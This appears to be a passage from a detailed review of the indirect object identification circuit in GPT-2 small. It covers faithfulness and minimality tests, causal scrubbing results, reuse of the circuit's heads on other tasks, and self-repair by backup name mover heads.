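The naive circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.1, less than a quarter of the full circuit's 0.46. By this criterion alone, a researcher would prefer the naive circuit, even though Wang and colleagues had good reason to include the 13 heads it leaves out.

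The likely reason is that the omissions cancel out. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit difference, so leaving them out raises the circuit's score. Removing both Negative Name Movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The Backup Name Movers and the fuzzy heads mostly raise the logit difference, so leaving them out lowers the score. A researcher who looks only at the total therefore cannot tell whether the circuit is complete or its omissions cancel out.

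The completeness tests partly separate the full circuit from the naive one, which Wang and colleagues built to be inadequate. When they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit did much worse than the model. The full circuit's additional heads therefore explain some of what the model does when it loses other heads. But under the greedy search, the hardest of the tests, the two circuits reached similarly large incompleteness scores.

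Errors can also cancel between prompts, because F averages over all prompts before the circuit is compared with the model. Suppose the model scores 5 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so the faithfulness gap is zero, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. A reviewer for ICLR 2023, the conference that published the paper, raised this problem and contrasted the measure with the mean absolute difference, which would be 2 here.

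The original measure can reasonably be defended if the aim is to explain the model's average preference for the recipient, on the grounds that some variation between prompts is noise that the explanation need not capture. This defence doesn't apply if the aim is to explain why the model fails on a particular prompt, because that requires the circuit to match the model prompt by prompt.

### Whether every head is necessary

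To test minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find a set K for each head that made the head's contribution visible. They usually removed the rest of the head's group first, so that the other heads could not compensate for its removal. The table gives five of their 26 results.

| Head | Removed first | Score before its removal | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (Induction) | The other Induction Heads | 2.12 | 0.97 |
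| 7.3 (S-Inhibition) | The other S-Inhibition Heads | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.0 (Backup Name Mover) | Other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Every head passed the test by changing the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The change is 32% for head 5.5 but barely above 1% for head 9.0. The result supports the claim that the circuit contains no irrelevant heads. It gives much less support to the idea that all 26 heads matter equally, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

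The test is also lenient. A head passes if removing it changes the score enough, in either direction, for just one choice of K. Removing 9.6 when 9.9 and 10.0 were already gone raised the score, even though 9.6 is one of the three heads that supposedly deliver the answer. Passing therefore shows that a head has some effect in some damaged version of the circuit, but the head could still be doing something other than its proposed role.

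Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into stricter statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits, treating each as a set of edges. They tested three properties:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- Independence: once the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the original model's.
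- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The indirect object circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits that researchers had written into models by hand passed all three, so the standard is attainable. Of the four circuits found in trained models, one for continuing repeated text passed two tests and one for completing programmers' documentation passed one.

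The two minimality results are compatible because Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first, while Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. A Backup Name Mover that does little until other heads are removed can pass the 2022 test, yet its edges may look superfluous in the later one. Failing the equivalence test is also a weak criticism, since a circuit that scored slightly below the model on nearly every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits from trained models, though not ideal, are far from random selections of edges.

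### Mechanisms left unexplained

The three criteria concern only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all 12 of the model's MLPs running in every test, so the 87% is the combined performance of 26 heads and those MLPs. They focused on heads because the task requires moving information between positions, but an MLP can still change a head's output before a later head uses it.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues measured how much the MLPs matter by ablating them. Removing the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model on average favoured John. Removing any one of the other 11 had little effect, but removing all 11 together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

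As in the OR example, components that seem dispensable when ablated one at a time are necessary as a group. This doesn't show what the MLPs do. They might process information about the repeated name, or they might only keep the residual stream in a form that later heads can use, and ablating 11 layers at once would cause damage in either case. The circuit therefore doesn't explain the role of the MLPs, although it could not work without them, and its authors left a closer study for later.

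They also did not study the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before each component takes it as input and again before the model computes the logits. When measuring how strongly a head writes towards a name, Wang and colleagues tried to account for the final layer norm, but found the methods complicated and got similar correlations with and without them. This is some reassurance about the Name Movers' copying, but little evidence about the other layer norms.

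A more surprising gap concerns the S-Inhibition Heads, which work by attending from the end of the prompt to the second "John". Wang and colleagues say they do not understand what causes this attention, even though the heads are central to their account and removing all four lowered the circuit's score to 0.24. They found no earlier head with a significant direct effect on the heads' queries, and their search through the keys added only the three fuzzy heads. They came to suspect that many components each contribute a little, and path patching can easily miss such small effects.

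Wang and colleagues lacked the time for some checks on the earlier heads. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they had wanted to examine whether the weights that control attention match a token with its earlier copy, and whether the heads' output weights copy positional information. For the Induction Heads, they skipped a similar analysis of the weights and did not investigate how these heads produce a signal about position. The evidence for both groups' roles therefore comes from where the heads attend and what happens when a researcher replaces their outputs.

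### Prompts that repeat the recipient

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict which prompts would confuse the model. If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To repeat the recipient's name as well, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part of the prompt that introduces John and Mary and the part where John gives something away.

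The extra sentence might disturb the model no matter whom it names. To control for this, they used the same sentences with the subject's name, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the recipient | Subject ranked above recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
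| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the recipient made the model favour the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The control slightly improved performance, so the added length cannot explain the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, and it came from testing a prediction on prompts the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

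The same result is also evidence that the three-step procedure doesn't fully describe the model. Both names occur twice in these prompts, so dropping repeated names leaves no answer, but GPT-2 small still ranked the recipient first on about 77% of them. A post titled *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t* points this out and asks what evidence would explain the model's success. Since the name counts are tied, something else must favour Mary, either a weaker signal inside the circuit or a mechanism outside it.

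Wang and colleagues noted that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort, although one team member needed only about an hour of thought to find them. They also saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that cannot arise in the original prompts and that their analysis doesn't cover. They left to later work the question of how the 26 heads behave on such prompts when the rest of the model is ablated.

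### Lessons and peer review

In an early version of the work, the researchers mistakenly took the averages for mean ablation from task prompts instead of ABC prompts. Those averages keep the information that a name was repeated, so ablating the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had almost no effect, and the heads seemed unimportant. When the researchers switched to ABC prompts, they found that the circuit depended on these heads. For example, removing the Duplicate Token Heads cuts the circuit's score to 0.60.

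The researchers also suspected that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one most active on average. The model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40% across prompts, and they had no good explanation for this variation. The meaning of the sentence could matter too. If Elizabeth decides to give someone a bone, "a dog" is a plausible completion, whereas a kiss more strongly suggests a person. Experiments that average over every template and object would miss components that respond to such differences.

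The authors called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They picked the task largely because a short, exact procedure solves it, and they expected such a behaviour to rest on a single circuit with distinct parts. Most of what a language model does may instead come from many weak correlations spread over many components. By their own assessment, then, indirect object identification is probably easier to explain than the behaviours people most want to understand. This makes the gaps in the circuit more worrying, because they appeared on a task chosen to be favourable.

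One conference reviewer objected that the submission described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", when the experiments measure only whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John". The program chairs asked Wang and colleagues for a more critical discussion of limitations and told them to justify their claims or tone them down. The two published abstracts differ in emphasis as well as in the number of heads. The abstract on the conference website says the task "requires logical reasoning", but the full paper's abstract does not.

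The reviewers' points about wording don't affect the measurements, but their objection to averaging does, and so does the greedy search. By the time they published the circuit, the researchers had come to believe that causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, was a more robust way to validate a circuit.

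## The causal scrubbing test of the circuit

Ablating every head outside the circuit tests whether the circuit contains the right heads, but reveals little about the connections between them, because each circuit head can still read whatever the other circuit heads have written, whether or not the diagram connects them. Causal scrubbing tests the connections as well. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed it as a general replacement for the ablations that researchers had been designing by hand for each project. They credit the work on the indirect object circuit as a strong inspiration.

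### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing needs a measurable behaviour, such as the mean logit difference over a set of prompts, and an explanation of how the model produces it. If the explanation is correct, we should be able to replace many of the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) without changing the behaviour. The method makes as many of these replacements as the explanation permits.

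1. Draw the model's computation as a graph. Draw the explanation as a smaller graph, in which each node stands for a feature of the input, and match each of its nodes to a node in the model. Any model node without a match is irrelevant according to the explanation.
2. Split the model into separate paths and give each path its own copy of the input. A component that feeds two others now appears twice, and its two copies can receive different inputs.
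3. Work backwards from the output. Replace each matched activation with its value on a random input that has the same feature. Replace each irrelevant activation with its value on any random input.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the average result with the original model's.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the method with a small model that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second, and component D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. The third number is irrelevant, and so is component C, which also feeds D. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes". One round of replacements might look like this:

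| Component | What the new input must preserve | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 2) |
| B | The second number does not exceed 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 9) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 5) |

A keeps only the 6 from its new input, and B keeps only the 1. The other two numbers for each come from further random inputs. Nothing from (5, 6, 7) is left, and B's result has changed from "yes" to "no", but D should still output "yes" because A's check succeeds. If D depends on C, or A depends on the third number, the random values will sometimes produce the wrong answer and the average performance will fall.

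An explanation can also specify only which connections matter, not what information they carry. The paths it includes then keep the original input, and all other paths receive a random one. Chan and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on induction heads in a two-layer language model, and the test of the indirect object circuit used a similar set-up.

### Two tests of the circuit's connections

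Variengien, a co-author of the circuit paper, ran the test at Redwood Research and posted the results in a forum comment on the team's 28 October 2022 post about lessons from the project. The comment most likely dates from late 2022 or 2023, because it refers to the Induction Head experiments, which date from around November 2022, and people were already discussing it by about the start of 2024.

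In each trial, the circuit's paths received the original prompt, and all other paths received a prompt from the same template with a random subject and recipient. If the original was "Mary and John … John", the other paths might have received "Alice and Bob … Bob". Variengien ran the test in two ways, which differ mainly in how they treat the MLPs.

In the run with MLPs, the circuit's paths could pass through any MLP. Induction Head 5.5, for example, might affect S-Inhibition Head 7.9 partly through the MLP in layer 6, and that route kept its true value. Only the circuit's heads received the original prompt, and only at the positions and through the queries, keys and values that the published diagram shows. This run tests the 2022 claim more directly, because the circuit paper left the MLPs running and did not try to explain them.

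The run without MLPs kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, so the route from head 5.5 through the layer 6 MLP carried information from the wrong prompt. The Name Movers' keys and values could come only from the first MLP at the two names.

This second run allowed more components to feed information into the circuit. All heads and MLPs, including those outside the circuit, could contribute to the queries of the S-Inhibition, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the keys and values of the Duplicate Token Heads, and the values of the Previous Token Heads. The allowance for the S-Inhibition Heads matters because Wang and colleagues had not determined what makes those heads attend to the second "John".

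| | With MLPs | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs between circuit heads | Original prompt | Other prompt |
| Heads outside the circuit | Other prompt | Other prompt, except where they feed the circuit's entry points |
| Mean logit difference | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original | 50% | 22% |

The circuit's connections preserve about half of the model's preference for the recipient when the MLPs are included. Without the MLPs, they preserve less than a quarter, even though heads outside the circuit could contribute at the entry points in that case. Much of what one circuit head passes to the next therefore seems to go through an MLP, or to depend on an MLP's output being consistent with it. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because running an MLP on the wrong prompt both removes the right information and adds information about other names.

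Neither run tests the proposed roles of the heads. A complete causal scrub would also replace, for instance, the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with their output on a different prompt that has the same position and token signals. Variengien left everything on the circuit's paths at its original value. If the heads also carry information that the 2022 account doesn't mention, that information still contributes to the score in these runs, and a complete scrub would probably give a lower score.

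### How precise the results are

The comment reports the first result as 1.854 ± 2.127, where 2.127 is the standard deviation across individual samples, not the margin of error of the mean. With 100 samples, the standard error of the mean is 2.127/√100, or about 0.21, so the true average is probably between 1.4 and 2.3. That is roughly 40% to 60% of the original logit difference.

The comment gives the same standard deviation, 2.127, for the run without MLPs, but its percentages differ, at 50% ± 57 with MLPs and 22% ± 64 without. The original logit difference in this sample must have been about 3.7 or 3.8, and 64% of that is about 2.4, so the repeated 2.127 is probably a copying error. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the average without MLPs lies between about 0.35 and 1.3, or 10% to 35% of the original. The results are precise enough to show that both averages are above zero and that removing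 the MLPs makes a real difference.

The scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, though. If they are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about 19% of prompts with the MLPs and about 36% without them. The full model does so on 0.7% of prompts.

Variengien called the measurements extremely noisy and did not know why. The original model's scores also vary, with a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean, and Variengien suggested that different names may activate different structures inside GPT-2 small. This can't easily explain all of the spread, because the original model's standard deviation is only about 1.1, half that of the scrubbed model. Some of the rest probably comes from choosing the second prompt at random, since some pairs of names may disturb the model more than others.

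### Why the score is so much lower than 87%

Mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit had preserved 87% of the logit difference. Variengien gave two reasons why causal scrubbing preserved much less.

Resampling does more damage than averaging, at least in this case. An average contains little information about any particular name, whereas a value from another prompt contains information about the wrong names. Chan and colleagues consider resampling the better test of whether a component is irrelevant. If the component's output contains no useful information about the current prompt, its output on another prompt should work equally well. An average may be a value that the component never produces, and the model's response to it can be unpredictable in either direction.

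They give a hypothetical example in which averaging hides an omission. A model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but can use M3 instead when M2 is switched off. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation has the same effect as switching M2 off. M3 takes over, performance stays high, and a researcher concludes that M2 was irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a normal-looking but wrong output, so M3 does not take over and performance falls. GPT-2 small has heads that take over when others fail, so the concern is realistic, but the example does not show that this happened in the 2022 test.

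The other reason is that causal scrubbing selects paths, while the 2022 test selected heads. Suppose the explanation in the earlier example is that information flows from X to Y to Z to the output. All three components belong to the circuit, so a test that ablates only components outside it leaves all eight paths intact. Causal scrubbing keeps only the path in the explanation and replaces the other seven.

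The same thing happens in the indirect object circuit. In the published account, Induction Heads at the second "John" influence the Name Movers only through the S-Inhibition Heads. But the Name Movers can also read the position of the second "John" directly, and in the 2022 test that position still contained the Induction Heads' correct output. Causal scrubbing replaces what the Name Movers read by this direct route. So missing connections between known heads could explain part of the lower score, even if no head is missing from the circuit.

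Variengien's test changed both things at once, so it can't show how much of the fall each one caused. Later researchers separately measured the difference between averaging and resampling.

The replacement prompts also differed between the tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, in which no name occurs twice, but the random prompts in the scrubbing test repeated a name. Variengien does not say whether they also kept the order of the names. If they did, paths outside the circuit still had the correct position signal, and the test was too lenient towards an explanation that omits those paths. If the order varied, some replacement prompts pointed to the recipient's place in the sentence and pushed the model towards the wrong name. The 50% is therefore the share of the work that survives a particular kind of interference, not the share that the circuit does in the normal model.

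The test is also hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to isolate. The paper reports that even these circuits were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. It validated them with mean ablation instead, and in early results just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. A large fall under causal scrubbing is therefore not unique to the indirect object circuit.

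Variengien concluded that the explanation was weaker than it had seemed from the 87%, but that the results were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. On this view, the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the recipient, but many other paths matter too, and nobody has a short description of them. This is a reasonable reading of the 50%, but it is harder to apply to the 22%, where most of the model's preference is gone, unless one accepts that the circuit was never meant to explain the MLPs.

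### Comparison with a parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues also applied causal scrubbing to a model that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Their main claims were that two heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and that a third checks whether every opening parenthesis has a later closing one to match. Scrubbing according to these claims recovered 88% of the model's loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Adding the claim that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis raised the figure to 93%.

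These figures are far higher than 50%, but they use a different scale. On the loss scale, 100% is the model's own loss of 0.0003, and 0% is a loss of 4.30, which the model gets when the researchers shuffle the right answers at random. That loss is very high because the model then gives high probability to the wrong answer on many strings. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573 and recover 87%. On the logit difference scale, a model that ignored the names in an indirect object prompt would score about zero and recover 0%. Chan and colleagues warn that their percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

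Accuracy better shows how well the main claims did. The scrubbed model recovered 93% of the loss and classified 91% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

The explanations also differ in scope. The main claims about the parenthesis checker concern what the three heads contribute to the final answer, and do not specify how earlier layers compute it. The indirect object circuit follows information through several groups of heads, so there are more connections for a test to break. When Chan and colleagues added more detailed claims about the inputs to their three heads, the recovered loss fell to 72%. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, more than twice that of the model that ignores its input, although it still classified 82% of strings correctly. The loss was high because the scrubbed model made its few errors with high confidence.

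## Reuse of the circuit's heads on another task

Tests on a single task can't show whether the 26 heads work only on that task or do something more general that the task requires. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a hint that some of the heads are more general. When they ran the model on repeated random tokens, most of the Name Mover and Backup Name Mover Heads wrote in the direction of the next token, and the Negative Name Movers wrote against it. The sequences had no people or grammar, so these heads can't be specific to names. But the researchers measured only what the heads wrote, not whether the model's predictions depended on it.

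In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (October 2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested whether a model uses the same heads in the same arrangement for a second task. They were responding to the common criticism that a circuit explains only one task. If a model solved each task differently, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

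### The Colored Objects task

Colored Objects is a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The model reads about three objects of different colours and must name the colour of one. Each prompt begins with a solved question of the same kind, followed by a test question such as "On the table, there is a green mug, a black leash, and a red bowl. What color is the leash?" The right answer is "Black". Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 17 objects and eight colours.

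GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so the study used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads. Heads with the same number in the two models, such as 9.9, are unrelated. Because the prompt included a solved example, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the test question. But it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

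### The original circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues first had to find the indirect object circuit in the larger model, which ranked the recipient above the subject on all 1,000 of their prompts. They used path patching, but in their example the replacement values come from a prompt with the other name as the subject, not from an ABC prompt. These values push the model towards the wrong name rather than being neutral.

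They found the same main stages as in GPT-2 small, with three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and many mover heads.

The main difference is the negative head, 19.1. Unlike the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the recipient's logit, it attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit. This helps the model, and 19.1 had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. The heads that determine where 19.1 attends are mostly separate from those that steer the movers.

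This evidence comes from path patching and from studying what individual heads attend to and write. It doesn't include an ablation of everything outside the circuit, so there is no figure comparable to the 87% for GPT-2 small. The reproduction shows that a second model has the same kinds of heads in the same order, but not how much of that model's behaviour they account for.

### The two circuits compared

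Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word, carry information about it to the end of the prompt and copy an answer from earlier in the text. In "Mary and John … John", the repeated word is the wrong answer, but in the question about the leash, the repeated word is "leash" and the right answer is next to its first mention.

| Stage | Indirect object task | Colored Objects | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
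| Detect the repetition | At the second "John" | At the second "leash" | Largely the same |
| Inform the movers | Inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | Content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about | Different |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy a name | Mover heads copy a colour | Largely the same |
| Lower a wrong answer | 19.1 lowers the subject's logit | 19.1 has little effect | Indirect object task only |

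The mover heads that the two tasks share differ in importance between them. Head 15.14 matters most for Colored Objects, where it contributes 28% of the logit difference, while head 18.5 matters much more for the indirect object task.

The content gatherer heads are mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15. They attend from the end of the prompt mostly to the object in the question and to the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. The model still named one of the three colours but no longer had information on which object the question was about.

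The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects too, but they do not help. They attend to the colours in the test question and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours over the right one. Replacing their output with values from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

This result is relevant to the open question of what makes the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". Repetition is probably not the only trigger, at least in GPT-2 medium, because the corresponding heads there also attend to colours that have not been repeated.

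### The 78% overlap

To measure the similarity, Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads by path-patching effect and kept the top 2% at each stage for each task. They report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

The 32 appears to be the number of distinct heads across the two circuits. Besides the 25 heads they share, one circuit has three inhibition heads and head 19.1, and the other has three content gatherers. On that count, the circuits have 29 and 28 heads, and each shares nearly nine-tenths of its heads with the other. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about two heads. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because heads in late layers are more likely to affect the output directly on any task.

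Merullo and colleagues warn that they cannot measure overlap exactly, because researchers have not agreed on how to decide which heads belong to a circuit. They chose 2% because it was the smallest share that included the heads they had identified for both tasks, and another cut-off could give a different overlap. A head also counts as shared even if it matters far more in one circuit than in the other, and the count excludes the MLPs.

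They also chose the second task deliberately. They knew Colored Objects from earlier work and had noticed that solving it seemed to require a similar strategy. In preliminary work on two less similar tasks, predicting a number greater than a given one and naming a country's capital, they found virtually no overlap with the indirect object circuit.

They also did not find a clear overlap in the two larger GPT-2 models, where they compared only the heads that directly affect the output. Different heads stood out on the two tasks, although both tasks seemed to involve mover heads. Larger models have more movers, so two tasks could use the same procedure with different copies of the same kind of head. The 78% figure therefore applies only to one pair of similar tasks in one model.

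### An intervention on four heads

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the inhibition heads could work on colours as they do on names. If so, making them attend to the wrong colours should shift the mover heads' attention to the right one. In the leash example, this means forcing the three inhibition heads and head 19.1, at the end of the prompt, to split their attention equally between "green" and "red".

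| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors. But the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. Inhibition head 12.3 also seems to have some direct effect on the output.

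The better evidence comes from the mover heads, whose attention the researchers did not set. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the intervention reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, raised their attention to the right colour by 2.7%, and roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer. Most of the important movers come before head 19.1, so the inhibition heads must have caused the changes in their attention.

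This is exactly the chain of effects expected from the circuit for names, and seeing it with colours is good evidence that the link between these heads doesn't depend on names. However, without intervention, GPT-2 medium barely benefits from the link on this task. Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing is the cause. The content gatherers work in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may act before the model has fully determined which object the question is about.

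### A common procedure or common infrastructure

Two tasks can use the same components either because they share a procedure or because every task needs those components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that Merullo and colleagues did not separate these explanations. It compares circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, addition and science questions, in five newer models.

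Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. If these results carry over to GPT-2, high overlap alone is poor evidence that two tasks use the same procedure.

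The objection applies only partly to the 2023 result. In one of the newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLPs, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They also found almost no overlap with the tasks about numbers and capitals, which suggests that the 25 common heads are not needed for every task, but they did not trace full circuits for those tasks. Removing the 25 heads and measuring how much performance drops on a range of unrelated tasks would test this more directly.

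*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks share many of the heads it studies, while unrelated tasks often use distinct sets. It also notes that a head used by several tasks often produces different outputs for each. Counting the heads that tasks share therefore can't establish that the tasks use the same procedure without evidence about what the heads do, such as the intervention on the inhibition heads.

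### Tests in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small performs too poorly on Colored Objects for the same comparison, so the 78% figure is not direct evidence about the original 26 heads. But other researchers have found that some of those heads contribute to other tasks in GPT-2 small.

In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo and colleagues tested the S-Inhibition Heads on shopping lists. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. As in the indirect object task, the repeated words are the wrong answers. The S-Inhibition Heads attended to these repeated words, and altering the heads' output changed which object Name Mover 9.9 attended to.

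The researchers then set part of the S-Inhibition Heads' output according to the right answer's place in the list. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. As with Colored Objects, the researchers supplied information about the answer, so the gain shows what the heads can control but doesn't measure how well the model uses them. On ordinary web text, the same heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the next word shouldn't repeat an earlier one. The name "S-Inhibition" is too narrow, because the heads also suppress words that are not subjects.

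Heads outside the 2022 circuit also appear to influence where Name Mover 9.9 attends. Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 writes in a direction that 9.9 reads strongly when forming its queries. Head 8.3 attends to words that would fit what comes next. In a text that mentions pork, for example, it attends to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking". The content gatherers in GPT-2 medium play a similar role, directing the mover heads to a suitable word, but the measured effect of 8.3 on 9.9 was small and inconsistent. Removing this signal hardly changed 9.9's preference for the recipient over the subject, so 8.3 doesn't seem to be a missing part of the indirect object circuit.

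Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. They found five heads that were important for at least two of the three kinds of sequence. Only one of them, Duplicate Token Head 0.1, is among the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit. Removing it from the sequence circuit lowered performance by 44% to 79%. It might detect repeated words in the prompts, which use the same phrase several times, or do early processing that many tasks need. The other four heads identify members of a sequence or help to produce the next one, which the indirect object task doesn't require.

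The overlap is larger for acronyms. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, used invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", which the model should abbreviate to "WVZ". They found a circuit of eight heads, and performance on the task improved slightly when they ablated everything else. Five of the eight heads are also on the 2022 list, compared with an average of between one and two for eight heads chosen at random.

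| Head | Role in the indirect object circuit | Role in the acronym circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came before | Pass information about one word's initial to the next word |
| 5.8 | Helps to detect the repeated name | Moves information about the words to the end of the prompt |
| 9.9 | Copies the recipient's name | Copies the next initial |
| 10.10 | Copies a name mainly when the Name Movers are disabled | Copies the next initial |

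Four of the five heads have similar functions in both circuits. They either move information forward by about one token or copy a word or letter that they attend to. This similarity supports the view that GPT-2 small combines general-purpose parts, but the evidence comes from comparing two published lists, not from an experiment on both tasks.

The same comparison shows the limits of the 2022 labels. Head 5.8 acts at the second mention of the subject in one task and at the end of the prompt in the other. Head 10.10 is a "backup" for names, but it is one of the four main copying heads for acronyms even when no other head is disabled. Similarly, Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2 copies digits. Wang and colleagues' labels can accurately describe what these heads do with two names and still omit most of what they do in GPT-2 small.

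## Heads that oppose or replace the Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that ablating the three Name Movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%. The ablation should have removed most of the difference, but heads in the last layers compensated. The Negative Name Movers, which normally lower Mary's logit, lowered it less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise the logit difference. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair.

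Wang and colleagues did not know how or why other heads replace the Name Mover Heads. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

Wang and colleagues picked the eight Backup Name Movers by a cut-off of 2% on the effect after the ablation, and the heads have little else in common. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the recipient and the subject and copy both names, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured a negative average effect for 11.2 in the intact model. Wang and colleagues noted that a different choice of Backup heads would hardly change how the circuit behaves.

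### Why a one-at-a-time search misses components

Suppose head A contributes 3 points to the logit difference and head B contributes nothing while A is working. If A fails, B contributes 2.8 points.

| Removed | A contributes | B contributes | Logit difference | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| A | | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | | | 0 | 3 |

The model cannot do the task without at least one of A and B, but a researcher who removes one head at a time would conclude that A hardly matters and B is irrelevant. The path patching used in 2022 does reveal that A matters, because it freezes the other heads and so prevents B from compensating. However, it still gives no reason to include B in the circuit.

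GPT-2 small shows a milder version of this pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated the three Name Movers on its own prompts, which reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the Name Movers and the eight Backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by a standard patching measure, and the four Backup heads that most resemble Name Movers placed between 15th and 128th.

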